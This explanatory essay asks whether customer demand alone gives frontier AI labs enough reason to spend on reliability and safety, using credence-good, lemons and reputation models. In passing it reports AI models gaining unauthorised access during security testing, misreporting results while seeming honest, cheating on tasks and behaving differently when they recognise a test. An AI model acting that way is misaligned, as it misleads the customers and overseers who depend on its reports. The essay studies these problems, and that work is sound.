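# Does market demand alone provide too little reliability and safety in frontier AI?

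## What would it mean for the market to provide too little safety?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. They write text and software, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Labs such as OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) train these models and sell access to businesses, public bodies and individuals. Making a model reliable and safe costs money, but a lab that depends on sales has a reason to spend some, because customers don't want a product that fails or hurts them. Economists asked whether that reason is strong enough for other products long before anyone asked about AI. The answer depends on how much customers can find out about the product and on who gets hurt when it fails.

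### Who sells, who buys and how

The market for frontier AI is young and has grown very fast. Citing the company's October 2026 prospectus, Rijo reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026) that Anthropic took in $41 million in 2023, its first year of commercial sales, and about $4.6 billion in 2025. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, put its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 alone at $17 billion. Anthropic is a fairly clean case for a question about buyers because it sells no advertising and its revenue comes from people and firms that pay to use its models.

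Most customers pay for what they use. A business connects its own software to the model and pays for each token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) put usage fees from business customers at about $13.1 billion, roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Much of this revenue comes with no long-term commitment, and contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been trying to change that by offering cheaper tokens to companies that sign multi-year deals with a fixed minimum spend. *Meet the father of Claude*, from the investment blog inter.capital, also describes contracts that reserve capacity at a fixed rate and a $20-a-month consumer subscription.

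Subscriptions matter more at OpenAI. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ChatGPT has over 100 million paying subscribers, counting individual and business plans, and about 1.2 billion weekly users. So about one user in twelve pays. The rest can stop using ChatGPT, but they have no payment to withhold. Even at OpenAI, businesses now bring in most of the revenue, according to remarks its president, Greg Brockman, made in November 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed them from Reuters in *OpenAI总裁称公司大部分收入来自企业销售，预计2027年做好上市准备* (2026).

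Labs also sell through online marketplaces that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run for their cloud customers. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through these marketplaces, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026). These companies also supply computing power to Anthropic and compete with it for users. Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Customers that large can question a lab in ways that a $20 subscriber can't.

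Many people use a lab's model without buying it from the lab. A deployer is a business that builds the model into a product or service for its own customers, as when a bank runs its help desk on Claude. The research firm Forrester, in *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, tells companies to expect Claude inside software they already use, whether or not they chose it. An end user can complain to the deployer or leave it, but this affects the lab only if the deployer passes the complaint on or takes its own business elsewhere.

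In theory, buyers have a lot of leverage, because a lab with large fixed bills needs to keep its customers. According to Kahn, Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of future computing and owes much of that however little its customers use.

### Reliability, safety and alignment

What buyers might want from a lab comes in several kinds, and a lab can do well on one while neglecting another.

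Reliability is how consistently a model does its task correctly and without hidden errors. Suppose a company asks a model to reconcile a year of invoices, and the model skips eleven of them and reports that the totals match. This is a serious reliability failure because the output looks just like a correct one.

Safety is how well a model, and the way a lab trains and runs it, avoids harm to users and others. A reliable model can be unsafe, for example if it writes a thousand convincing letters to pensioners when a fraudster asks for them. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies, Nolan reports. Some of those customers may not have hurt anyone, but when a customer wants something harmful, the revenue from that customer gives the lab an incentive to be less safe.

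Alignment is work to make a model pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. Anthropic disclosed incidents in which its model gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security testing. People can disagree about how much of the fault lay with the model and how much with the test setup, but alignment work is meant to prevent capable systems from exceeding the limits people intended. Poor alignment may first appear as an ordinary error or accident, so a buyer who encounters one can't always tell whether poor alignment caused it.

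### Two places to stop spending

A lab can nearly always make its AI safer by spending more, but its spending should have a limit. The first dollars go to cheap fixes that prevent a lot of harm, and later dollars prevent less and less. We need to know how much spending is enough before we can say whether the market provides too little safety.

The market provides too little safety if spending one more dollar on it would prevent more than a dollar of harm, counting harm to everyone affected. This can happen because a profit-seeking lab stops spending on safety when another dollar would earn back less than a dollar, whether through higher prices or through winning and keeping customers.

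The harm prevented by one more dollar of safety spending has three parts: harm to customers that they can tell it prevents (*V*), harm to customers that they can't tell it prevents (*U*), and harm to everyone else (*E*). Customers will pay at most *V* for it, so the lab stops spending once *V* has fallen to 1. It would be better for society if spending continued until *V* + *U* + *E* had fallen to 1. At the lab's stopping point, another dollar would still prevent about 1 + *U* + *E* dollars of harm. The market therefore provides about the right amount of safety if *U* and *E* are both close to zero, and too little if either is large.

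Underprovision is not certain. Customers can overestimate a danger, and a lab could then profit by selling them protection that does very little. Some safety work also makes a model more useful, which earns the lab money in addition to preventing harm. Putting a dollar value on a death or a stolen identity is contentious, so even people who agree on the definition will disagree about where society's stopping point lies.

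The profit-seeking lab is a simplification too. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, made the same assumption in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), though they did not find it plausible. The people who run, fund and work in AI companies care how their products affect others. Such motives rarely push against safety, so the three treated pure profit-seeking as a sort of worst case. They also warned that treating companies as purely profit-seeking can be self-fulfilling.

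The labs' own papers and plans give mixed evidence on whether they act only for profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants its staff to concentrate on short-term revenue ahead of its own share offering. Assuming that labs act only for profit is still useful for studying demand, even where the assumption is false, because if a lab builds a safeguard at a loss out of conscience, the buyers' money did not pay for it.

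### A $30 million safeguard

Some invented numbers make the gap easier to see. A lab is considering a safeguard that would cost $10 million and prevent $30 million of expected harm. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $3 billion disaster counts as $30 million. The $30 million breaks down as follows:

- $6 million is harm to customers that they can see, such as failures they have already run into.
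- $9 million is harm to customers that they can't see, such as quiet errors in work they never recheck.
- $15 million is harm to outsiders who never bought anything from the lab.

Society would gain a net $20 million if the lab built the safeguard. But the lab can charge its customers at most $6 million for it, so it would lose at least $4 million and does not build it. If the customers were fully informed, they would pay up to $15 million. The lab would then profit by up to $5 million, so it would build the safeguard. The outsiders would get their $15 million of protection free, because the customers would buy the safeguard for their own benefit.

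The obstacle was an information asymmetry, which means that the seller knows more about the product's quality than the buyer does. Askell and colleagues compare AI models with aviation software, whose safety passengers can't evaluate directly. People who can't tell how risky a system is can't offer less for a riskier one or put pressure on companies that skimp on safety. In some cases buyers can't judge the quality even after using the product, which economists then call a credence good. Askell and colleagues also raise the possibility that the lab may not know how risky its own model is. Even a fully candid lab would then leave its customers unaware of part of that $9 million, and an overconfident lab would unintentionally spend too little on safety.

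Externalities are a separate problem. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to the sale. Askell and colleagues use the example of a 2018 recall of over 8,000 Volkswagens for a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger the people in the car, who have some reason to pay for better ones, but also pedestrians and other drivers, who had no say in the purchase. Even if the buyer had better information about the brakes, the car's price would not reflect the harm to pedestrians.

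If the safeguard costs $10 million, the externality does not affect the outcome, because informed customers would pay the full cost on their own. The table below varies the cost to show when the externality does matter. In the table, a lab "answers for outsiders" if it has to pay for the harm its model does to them, so preventing $15 million of that harm saves the lab $15 million.

| Cost of the safeguard | Market as it stands (worth $6m to the lab) | Customers fully informed ($15m) | Lab answers for outsiders, customers uninformed ($21m) | Both ($30m) |
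|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5m | built | built | built | built |
| $10m | not built | built | built | built |
| $20m | not built | not built | built | built |
| $25m | not built | not built | not built | built |
| $35m | not built | not built | not built | not built |

The $35 million safeguard costs more than the harm it prevents, so leaving it unbuilt is not a market failure. The lab would not build the $20 million safeguard even if customers knew everything about the model. It would build the $25 million one only if both problems were fixed.

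These figures overstate what the lab would earn, because they assume it can charge customers the full value of a safeguard. In practice, customers bargain and rivals undercut its price. If the safeguard costs $10 million and customers are fully informed, the lab must capture at least two thirds of their $15 million benefit to break even. If it can capture only half, it will again choose not to build the safeguard.

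### Market demand without the law

Askell and colleagues name three usual incentives for a company to make its products safe: market forces, liability law, and regulation. In the market, customers pay more for safer products or refuse dangerous ones, and a company that sells something harmful loses its reputation. Liability law lets people harmed by a product sue the company for compensation. Regulation, by government or by the industry itself, can require tests, force companies to disclose what they know, or ban a product.

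"Market demand alone" means market forces without liability law or regulation. For the safeguard, this means the lab counts only what its customers will pay. Liability could make the lab also count the outsiders' $15 million, provided the victims can trace the harm and prove it. Regulation could inform the customers or require the lab to build the safeguard.

A standard result is that companies should invest the socially optimal amount in safety if markets function well and both companies and customers have perfect information about a product's expected harm. Askell and colleagues cite this result but argue that AI is far from meeting its conditions. "Function well" here has to rule out harm to outsiders, or else the $20 million safeguard would be a counterexample.

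The safety of industries such as pharmaceuticals is weak evidence about what customer demand would achieve by itself. Drug companies sell complicated and dangerous products fairly safely, even though they have plenty to gain from getting to market first. But Askell and colleagues think such industries most likely avoid cutting safety to a minimum because regulation, liability and market forces together have made companies bear more of the cost of failure.

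The same difficulty affects evidence about AI buyers. A hospital that questions a lab closely before signing a contract may want to protect its patients, or it may want to avoid being sued by them. In the second case, some of what looks like market demand comes from liability law. The law can also weaken demand, because a buyer who believes that a regulator has already checked a model has less reason to check it.

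## Which kinds of reliability and safety can a buyer check?

Customers pay for a safeguard only to the extent that they can tell it prevents harm, so what a lab earns from building one depends on what its customers can find out. A customer can look up a model's price and will learn about its common mistakes within a few weeks, but may use the model every day for years without noticing other faults.

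### Search, experience and credence qualities

The economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods from experience goods in 1970. A buyer can judge a search good by inspecting it before paying, but has to buy or use an experience good to find out how good it is. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good.

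Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers can't judge even after use. Their typical example was repair work. A driver who pays $900 for a repair can tell that the car runs again, but not whether a $90 repair would have been enough. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, say the problem arises because the seller has expertise that the customer lacks, and because it is cheaper for one person to do both the diagnosis and the work. The person who recommends the repair is then also paid for doing it. Darby and Karni argued that sellers would keep prescribing too much even in a competitive market.

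Economists use the term "credence good" in two ways, as Dulleck and colleagues explain. Some mean cases like car repair, where buyers don't know what they need but can see how things turned out. Others include any good whose quality is expensive to judge even after purchase. For example, someone who wants organic tomatoes or dolphin-friendly tuna knows what they want but can't tell by taste whether they got it.

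### When the market works anyway

Credence goods don't always lead to fraud. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) built a simple model to find out when sellers have an incentive to be honest. Each customer has either a minor or a major problem and doesn't know which. A cheap treatment fixes only the minor problem, while an expensive one fixes both. An expert diagnoses the problem, provides a treatment and bills the customer.

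An expert such as a car mechanic can cheat by undertreating (providing a cheap fix for a major problem), overtreating (providing an expensive fix for a minor one) or overcharging (billing for the expensive fix after providing the cheap one). The customer notices only undertreatment, because it leaves the car broken.

In the model, the market removes the incentive to cheat under three conditions:

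- Customers are alike, both in their chance of having the major problem and in how much they value a fix.
- A customer who gets a diagnosis goes on to have the treatment from the same expert.
- Either verifiability or liability holds. Verifiability means that the customer can see and prove which treatment the expert supplied. Liability means that the expert can't get away with a cheap treatment when the customer needed the expensive one.

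Verifiability keeps sellers honest through their prices. Suppose an oil change costs a garage $50 and a new engine costs it $3,000. If the garage charges $100 and $4,000, it makes $50 on the oil and $1,000 on the engine, so it will tell every customer to replace the engine. Customers can foresee this, so they will go to a rival that charges $100 and $3,050, which makes $50 either way and has no reason to lie. Under liability, prices instead tend towards a single price for any repair, as Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) explain in *Credence goods in the literature*. The garage then gains nothing by exaggerating the problem, and unnecessary work only raises its costs.

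If neither condition holds, experts always supply the cheap treatment, and customers who expect this may stop buying altogether.

Dulleck and colleagues tested the theory on 936 people who played buyers and sellers in a laboratory market. The theory predicted that either liability or verifiability would be enough, but in the experiment liability made a large difference and verifiability made little or none. This result is discouraging for a market that has to rely on demand alone, because liability comes mostly from the law, although a warranty can provide some of it.

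### Where AI fits the theory badly

Billing is one part of the AI business that fits the repair-shop model well. Customers pay by the token but often can't check the count, especially when the provider keeps the model's reasoning hidden. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) draws the comparison with credence goods and argues that providers have a significant financial incentive to exploit this. *Token Inflation* (2026) also discusses providers that serve a cheaper model than the one they advertise. This would be overcharging if the cheaper model was good enough for the task and undertreatment if it wasn't. Researchers have designed audits to detect such practices, but *Token Inflation* demonstrates ways for a dishonest provider to inflate its counts and still pass. Neither paper is evidence that any leading lab does any of this.

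The analogy with a mechanic is weaker in other respects. A mechanic looks at your car and decides what to do to it, whereas a lab sells the same model to millions of people. Zhang, Li and Bao (2026) note this difference in *AI as a Credence Good* but still think the analogy is strong. A company that wants its invoices reconciled also knows what it needs, unlike the mechanic's customer. Like someone buying organic tomatoes, it has trouble telling whether it got what it wanted.

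The theory also assumes that an undertreated customer finds out. A driver knows when the car won't start, but a company that receives a neat but wrong account reconciliation may file it without noticing the error. Equal mark-ups can't fix this, because the lab is choosing how much care to put into the only treatment it sells, rather than which of two treatments to sell. Liability doesn't help much either if nobody notices the error.

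### Sorting a model's properties

Price and speed are search qualities. Zhang and colleagues list both, along with interface quality, among the things users can usually observe. The price of a whole task is slightly harder to predict because it depends on how many tokens the model uses, but a short trial gives a fair estimate.

Everyday error rates are experience qualities. If a model gets one invoice in twenty wrong, a clerk who checks a hundred will find about five mistakes. Rare failures are also experience qualities in principle, but finding them takes so many checks that for most buyers they are in effect credence qualities.

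Silent errors are harder to check, because a buyer may see one and not recognize it. Zhang and colleagues' examples are fabricated citations, software that fails only in unusual cases, and medical advice that persuades a non-expert. Even specialists can miss such errors. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks designed to elicit cheating. The automatic grader flagged a few runs. After skimming them, peralice thought the grader had a bug, because the model's account of its work looked honest. But the model had misreported the numbers in its own code, and the differences mattered.

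Resistance to misuse is a credence quality for a different reason. Most buyers never try to misuse the model, so they learn almost nothing about this resistance from ordinary use. A bank can pay people to attack the model on its own help desk, but it can't observe what the same model will do for a fraudster with a separate account.

Hidden goals are perhaps the hardest safety problem for a buyer to detect. A model that would pursue an unintended goal only when the stakes were high enough could perform excellently for years first. Until then, its record would look the same as that of a model with no such goal.

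| Property | Kind of quality | How a buyer could check | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per token, speed | Search | Read the price list, run a short trial | Very little |
| Everyday error rate | Experience | Check a few hundred outputs | Staff time |
| Token count, model actually served | Credence | Commission an audit | A dishonest provider may be able to fool it |
| Rare failures | Experience for the largest buyers, credence for the rest | Check tens of thousands of outputs | Cost, and new versions of the model |
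| Silent errors in work the buyer can't judge | Credence | Pay an expert to redo the work | This may cost more than the AI saves |
| Resistance to misuse | Credence | Hire people to attack the model | Real attackers may find something they missed |
| Hidden goals | Credence | Study the model's internal workings | Buyers of closed models have no access to these |
| Same behaviour in tests and in use | Credence | Compare test results with real use | The model may recognise the test |

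### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a buyer tries a model *n* times and finds no failures. This doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero, but it does make a high rate unlikely. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

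Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

A buyer who runs a pilot of 1,000 calls without a failure can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. At a million calls a month, there could still be as many as 3,000 failures a month. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the buyer needs about 30,000 calls without a failure. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean about 100 failures a month at that volume.

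Someone also has to check the results. At five minutes each, 30,000 checks take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. A model that only just meets the standard, with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, has a 5% chance of passing the test by completing 30,000 trials without a failure. A model with a tenth of that failure rate would pass about three times in four.

Choosing between two labs is harder still. To have an 80% chance of telling a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 2 in 10,000, a buyer would need to check roughly 185,000 outputs from each model. So a lab could halve its rate of rare failures and few of its customers could tell.

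These figures hold only if the checker catches every failure. If it catches only half, the bound doubles to 6/*n* and the buyer needs 60,000 clean trials. If it catches none, as can happen with silent errors, no number of trials is enough. The trials also have to resemble the buyer's real work. Running the same hundred prompts 300 times each produces 30,000 results but gives little information about the prompts the buyer left out.

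### New versions and recognised tests

The count applies to one version of a model. Trials of an old version are useful for judging a new one only to the extent that the two behave alike, and the buyer usually can't know this without testing again. A buyer who checks 5,000 outputs a month needs six months to reach 30,000, and the lab may well have replaced the model by then.

Even closely related versions of a model can behave very differently. On one of peralice's tasks that tempt models to cheat, Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs, and in 53% when a line at the start of the prompt identified the task as part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without that line and 7% with it. Peralice calls the results tentative, but they suggest that a buyer who relied on tests of 5.1 would misjudge both how often 5.2 cheats and how much the line changes its behavior.

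They also warn that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each closed family did best. This shows that many models can recognise a test when asked, but it doesn't establish that they would consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

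The evidence on whether models act on a suspicion that they are being tested is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks, including simulated robot control. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs where it suspected a test and 39% of its other runs, but such suspicion did not seem to affect outcomes systematically. In one run, a model reasoned that it was probably in a simulation and that refusing might be the correct answer, but then carried out the hazardous instruction.

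Hsu and Arnesen (2026), who work at OpenAI and could compare tests with real use, found a gap in the opposite direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. All six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large difference, in a direction that depended on whether the description was correct.

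I don't think a buyer can take much comfort from this disagreement.

Buyers don't know how to correct test results for the gap between a model's behavior in tests and in real use, because the size and direction of that gap vary between models. They could make the correction if every model failed, say, five times as often in real use as in tests, which is roughly the gap that peralice's extra line produced in Fable 5.2. In that case, 30,000 trials without a failure would show only that the real failure rate was below about 1 in 2,000.

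Labs don't always report how a model's awareness of being tested affects its results. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, looked at what Anthropic published about Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from one set of safety audits, Anthropic found internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting this shape a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, Anthropic said little or nothing about whether this made the model's behaviour look better or worse. Professional testers face this problem too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

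### What a bank can learn that a consumer can't

Large buyers may be able to check more than this suggests. A bank has engineers, keeps logs of what the model did, and can run a pilot before it commits. At a million calls a month, it makes 30,000 calls in about a day, while a consumer who asks 20 questions a day needs about four years. The bank also learns of many failures without looking for them, because ledgers don't balance and customers complain about missing payments. If it has 100 failures a month and catches them all, it can estimate the failure rate to within about 20% after a month. When the model is updated, the bank needs days or weeks to measure the rate again. Rare failures are therefore an experience quality for the bank, even though they are a credence quality for the consumer.

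Logs also help when models can recognise tests, since a pilot on live work is hardly a test. OpenAI uses a related method on its own models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how it removes identifying details from real conversations with a recent model and replays them with a new model before release. A bank with good logs could do something similar whenever a lab offered it an upgrade. The new model may still recognise the replay as a test. Li and colleagues found that how test-like a conversation looked depended partly on which model had written it, even after they regenerated up to nine of its latest messages.

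Sellers do seem to treat knowledgeable customers better. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations. Chiu and Karni cite an experiment in Athens in which taxi drivers took longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the city. Surgeons and drivers can judge each customer, but a lab that sells everyone the same model can't so easily be careless only with those who know less. If a bank's complaints lead the lab to fix a fault, consumers get the fix too. This protection is only partial, because labs sell several models at different prices and because banks complain about the faults that matter to them. Fixing bookkeeping errors, for example, does little for someone who asks the model about drug interactions.

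A buyer's size stops helping it detect failures when they are rare enough. At a million calls a month, a bank would encounter a one-in-100-million failure about once every eight years. If the lab's customers together made 10 billion calls a month, the same failure would happen about 100 times a month, spread across companies that don't share their logs. Only the lab could see the pattern, and only if customers report the failures or let it keep the records. The bank can check for misuse and hidden goals little better than a consumer can, because its logs cover only its own use and a model with a hidden goal may not yet have had an occasion to act on it.

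## What happens to quality when buyers cannot see it?

If customers can't tell careful work from careless work, a seller can save money by being careless. The market's own remedy is that a seller caught cutting corners loses customers. How well it works depends mostly on the chance of getting caught.

### Akerlof's used cars

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the classic account. The owner of a used car knows whether it is a good car or a "lemon", meaning a bad one. Buyers can't tell, so good cars and lemons sell at the same price. Some owners whose cars are much better than average find that price too low and keep them, which makes the average car on sale worse. Buyers then offer less, and more owners decide not to sell.

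In Akerlof's own example, the market disappears. To put it in dollars, suppose that cars' values to their owners are spread evenly between $0 and $2,000, and that each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $1,000 will sell. These cars are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody will pay $1,000. If the price falls to $750, the cars on sale are worth an average of only about $563 to buyers. At any price, the average car on sale is worth at most three quarters of that price to buyers, so no car is sold.

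Yet every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so the lost trade costs an average of $500 per car. Akerlof counts this loss among the costs of dishonesty, which harms both the people who get cheated and the honest sellers who can't prove their honesty.

The market for frontier AI is growing fast rather than collapsing. Buyers can see enough of what a model does to know it is worth paying for, so the lemons problem applies only to the qualities they can't see. Unlike Akerlof's car owners, AI labs choose how good their product will be.

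### When sellers choose how careful to be

Suppose careful work costs the seller 7 and is worth 12 to the buyer, while careless work costs 4 and is worth 6. The surplus from a sale, meaning its value to the buyer minus its cost to the seller, is 5 for careful work and 2 for careless work, so both buyer and seller could be better off if the seller were careful.

If buyers can't tell careful sellers from careless ones, a seller gets the same price either way and saves 3 by being careless. Buyers who understand this will pay at most 6, and a careful seller would lose money at that price. Every seller is therefore careless, and the surplus on each sale shrinks from 5 to 2. Economists call this a problem of hidden effort.

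Buyers in this example expect careless work, pay accordingly, and get what they expected, so nobody is cheated. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a market provides enough care. If buyers were more trusting and paid 10, they would lose 4 on each sale and the seller would make 6, but the work would be just as careless.

### How reputation keeps sellers careful

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked when the threat of losing future sales is enough to keep sellers honest without the courts. They assumed that buyers share everything they learn, so a firm that cheats one customer loses all its customers.

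Even then, firms cheat if competition has pushed the price of careful work down to its cost. A seller that charges 7 for work that costs 7 makes no profit, so it loses nothing when its customers leave. It earns more if it does careless work once, keeps the 3 it saves and closes down.

Buyers therefore have to pay more than the work costs. Klein and Leffler compare this reputation premium to "protection money". A seller earns the extra profit in each period while buyers trust it, and loses it if they catch the seller cutting quality. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, adds that the premium also repays sellers for investing in their reputation, because a new firm may have to sell good work at a low price until buyers trust it.

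How large must the premium be? Four quantities matter:

- *m* is the seller's margin, the profit it makes in each period by doing careful work for customers who trust it.
- *s* is what it saves in a period by being careless.
- *d* is the chance that buyers catch it if it is careless for one period.
- δ is the weight it puts on the next period, so that a dollar of profit next period is worth δ dollars now.

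Keeping its customers' trust from the next period onwards is worth δ*m* + δ²*m* + δ³*m* and so on, which adds up to δ*m*/(1 − δ). A careless period earns the seller an extra *s* but carries a chance *d* of losing all this. The seller therefore stays careful if

*s* ≤ *d* × δ*m*/(1 − δ)

which rearranges to

*m* ≥ *s*(1 − δ)/(δ*d*)

A seller who is careless in one period and isn't caught faces the same choice in the next. So if being careless for one period is unprofitable, being careless for several is unprofitable too.

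The table uses the saving of 3 from the example.

| Chance of getting caught (*d*) | Margin needed if δ = 0.9 | Margin needed if δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 60 |
| 0.01 | 33 | 300 |

The margin can't be more than 5, because careful work costs 7 and is worth 12 to the buyer. With δ = 0.9, reputation therefore keeps a seller careful only if the chance of getting caught is at least about 6.7%. If the chance were 1%, the seller would need a margin of 33 to stay careful, nearly three times what the product is worth to the buyer. A seller who cares much less about the future, with δ = 0.5, stays careful only if the chance of getting caught is at least 60%.

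Sellers may not be able to earn even a margin of 5. If buyers can get careless work at its cost of 4, they gain 2 from each purchase, so they will pay at most 10 for careful work. The margin is then at most 3, and reputation fails when *d* is below about 0.11. Klein and Leffler acknowledge that the premium can exceed what the extra quality is worth to buyers, and that nobody then supplies that quality. They think this is less likely for products such as drugs, where buying more of a worse product is a poor substitute for buying a better one.

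*Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro 1980), an earlier version of Shapiro's article, derives an equivalent formula differently. It gives safety features as an example of something buyers may fail to detect even after purchase. It also covers faults that always come to light, but only after a delay. With the numbers above and δ = 0.9, a seller whose carelessness takes nine periods to surface needs a margin of 4.7. If it takes ten periods, the seller needs 5.6, which is more than any buyer will pay.

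### How well the formula fits AI labs

For an AI lab, *d* is the chance that customers in general find out about a fault, which may be much higher than the chance that any one customer notices it. Because *d* is high for everyday bookkeeping errors and very low for hidden goals, a lab could have strong commercial reasons to fix the errors and almost none to look for hidden goals.

News of a failure also has to spread. Klein and Leffler note that the premium must be higher if buyers don't tell each other everything, if they forget, or if new, uninformed buyers keep arriving. All of this seems likely for AI, since companies rarely share their logs and the market is growing fast. Customers who hear about a failure may still stay. If only one in ten leaves, the lab loses only a tenth of its margin, which weakens its incentive as much as dividing *d* by ten.

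Many safeguards cost far less than the one in the example, where the seller saves 3 out of a cost of 7. If a safeguard costs 0.03 per period and the lab's margin is 5, the lab will keep it as long as skipping it carries at least a 1-in-1,500 chance of getting caught. This assumes that customers who catch the lab leave entirely rather than ask for a discount. Skipping a hundred such safeguards would save 3, but it would also make getting caught roughly a hundred times as likely. Reputation therefore gives labs the least reason to keep safeguards that are expensive relative to the chance that anyone notices their absence.

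Klein and Leffler also point out that a firm with growing demand needs a smaller premium, because it has more future business to lose. If the margin is expected to grow by 5% per period, a seller with δ = 0.9 and a 5% chance of getting caught needs a margin of about 3.5 today instead of 6.7.

Large investments can also act as collateral. Klein and Leffler argue that a firm is less tempted to cheat if it owns equipment it can't resell for what it paid. Anthropic's computing commitments might work this way, but only the part it couldn't recover by passing the computing on to someone else would count. But large bills may also leave a lab desperate for revenue this year, which lowers δ and makes it more tempting to skimp on quality.

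Shapiro shows that a legal minimum quality standard lowers the premium needed to sustain a reputation, because it limits how much a firm can save by cheating. If the lowest-quality work the law allowed cost 5.5 to produce instead of 4, the saving from carelessness would halve, and so would every margin in the table.

### An experiment with good and bad AI systems

People may not respond to hidden quality as sensibly as the buyers in these models do. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, tested this with 330 people recruited online. Each person made ten decisions about whether a picture showed signs of skin cancer, ten about whether to approve a loan, and ten about whether a hotel review was fake.

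For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned 30 coins for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, and they learned the result immediately. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons only 15%. Based on earlier research, Erlei and colleagues expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own.

Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, depending on the group. Participants didn't know the number, but they knew it stayed the same throughout. A new pool replaced the old one after every decision, so no system could build a reputation.

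The groups also differed in what they could find out:

- With no disclosure, participants saw only the systems' names.
- With partial disclosure, they also saw an accuracy score. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the lemons.
- With full disclosure, they saw a second score for the quality of the system's training data, which let them identify every lemon.

Each group with no or partial disclosure had 50 people. Erlei and colleagues tested full disclosure only with nine lemons, in a group of 30.

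The table shows how often someone who always delegated could expect to be right, calculated from the figures above.

| Lemons out of ten | Choosing at random | Choosing a high accuracy score | Choosing with full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | not tested |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | not tested |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 90% |

Since people could expect to get 55% on their own, a typical participant should always have delegated with three lemons. With six, they should have delegated only if they could see the accuracy scores, and with nine, only if they had full disclosure.

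Participants in the groups with no or partial disclosure delegated about 60% of decisions to AI when there were three lemons, 48% when there were six and 33% when there were nine. They were right to delegate less as the number of lemons rose, but they didn't cut back nearly enough. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and their estimates didn't improve significantly over the experiment. Demand was therefore a weak signal of quality, falling only by about half when the share of good systems fell from 70% to 10%.

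Partial disclosure had no clear effect on how often people delegated, but it helped them choose better systems. In each set of ten decisions, they earned about 36 more coins when three of the systems were lemons and 24 more when six were, or roughly one extra correct answer. With nine lemons, the gain was only 8 coins, too small to distinguish from chance.

Full disclosure was worth about 91 coins per set of ten, or three extra correct answers. But participants who could always identify a system that was right 90% of the time delegated only 58% of their decisions. This cost them an average of 147 coins each over the experiment. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control or distrust of AI may explain their reluctance.

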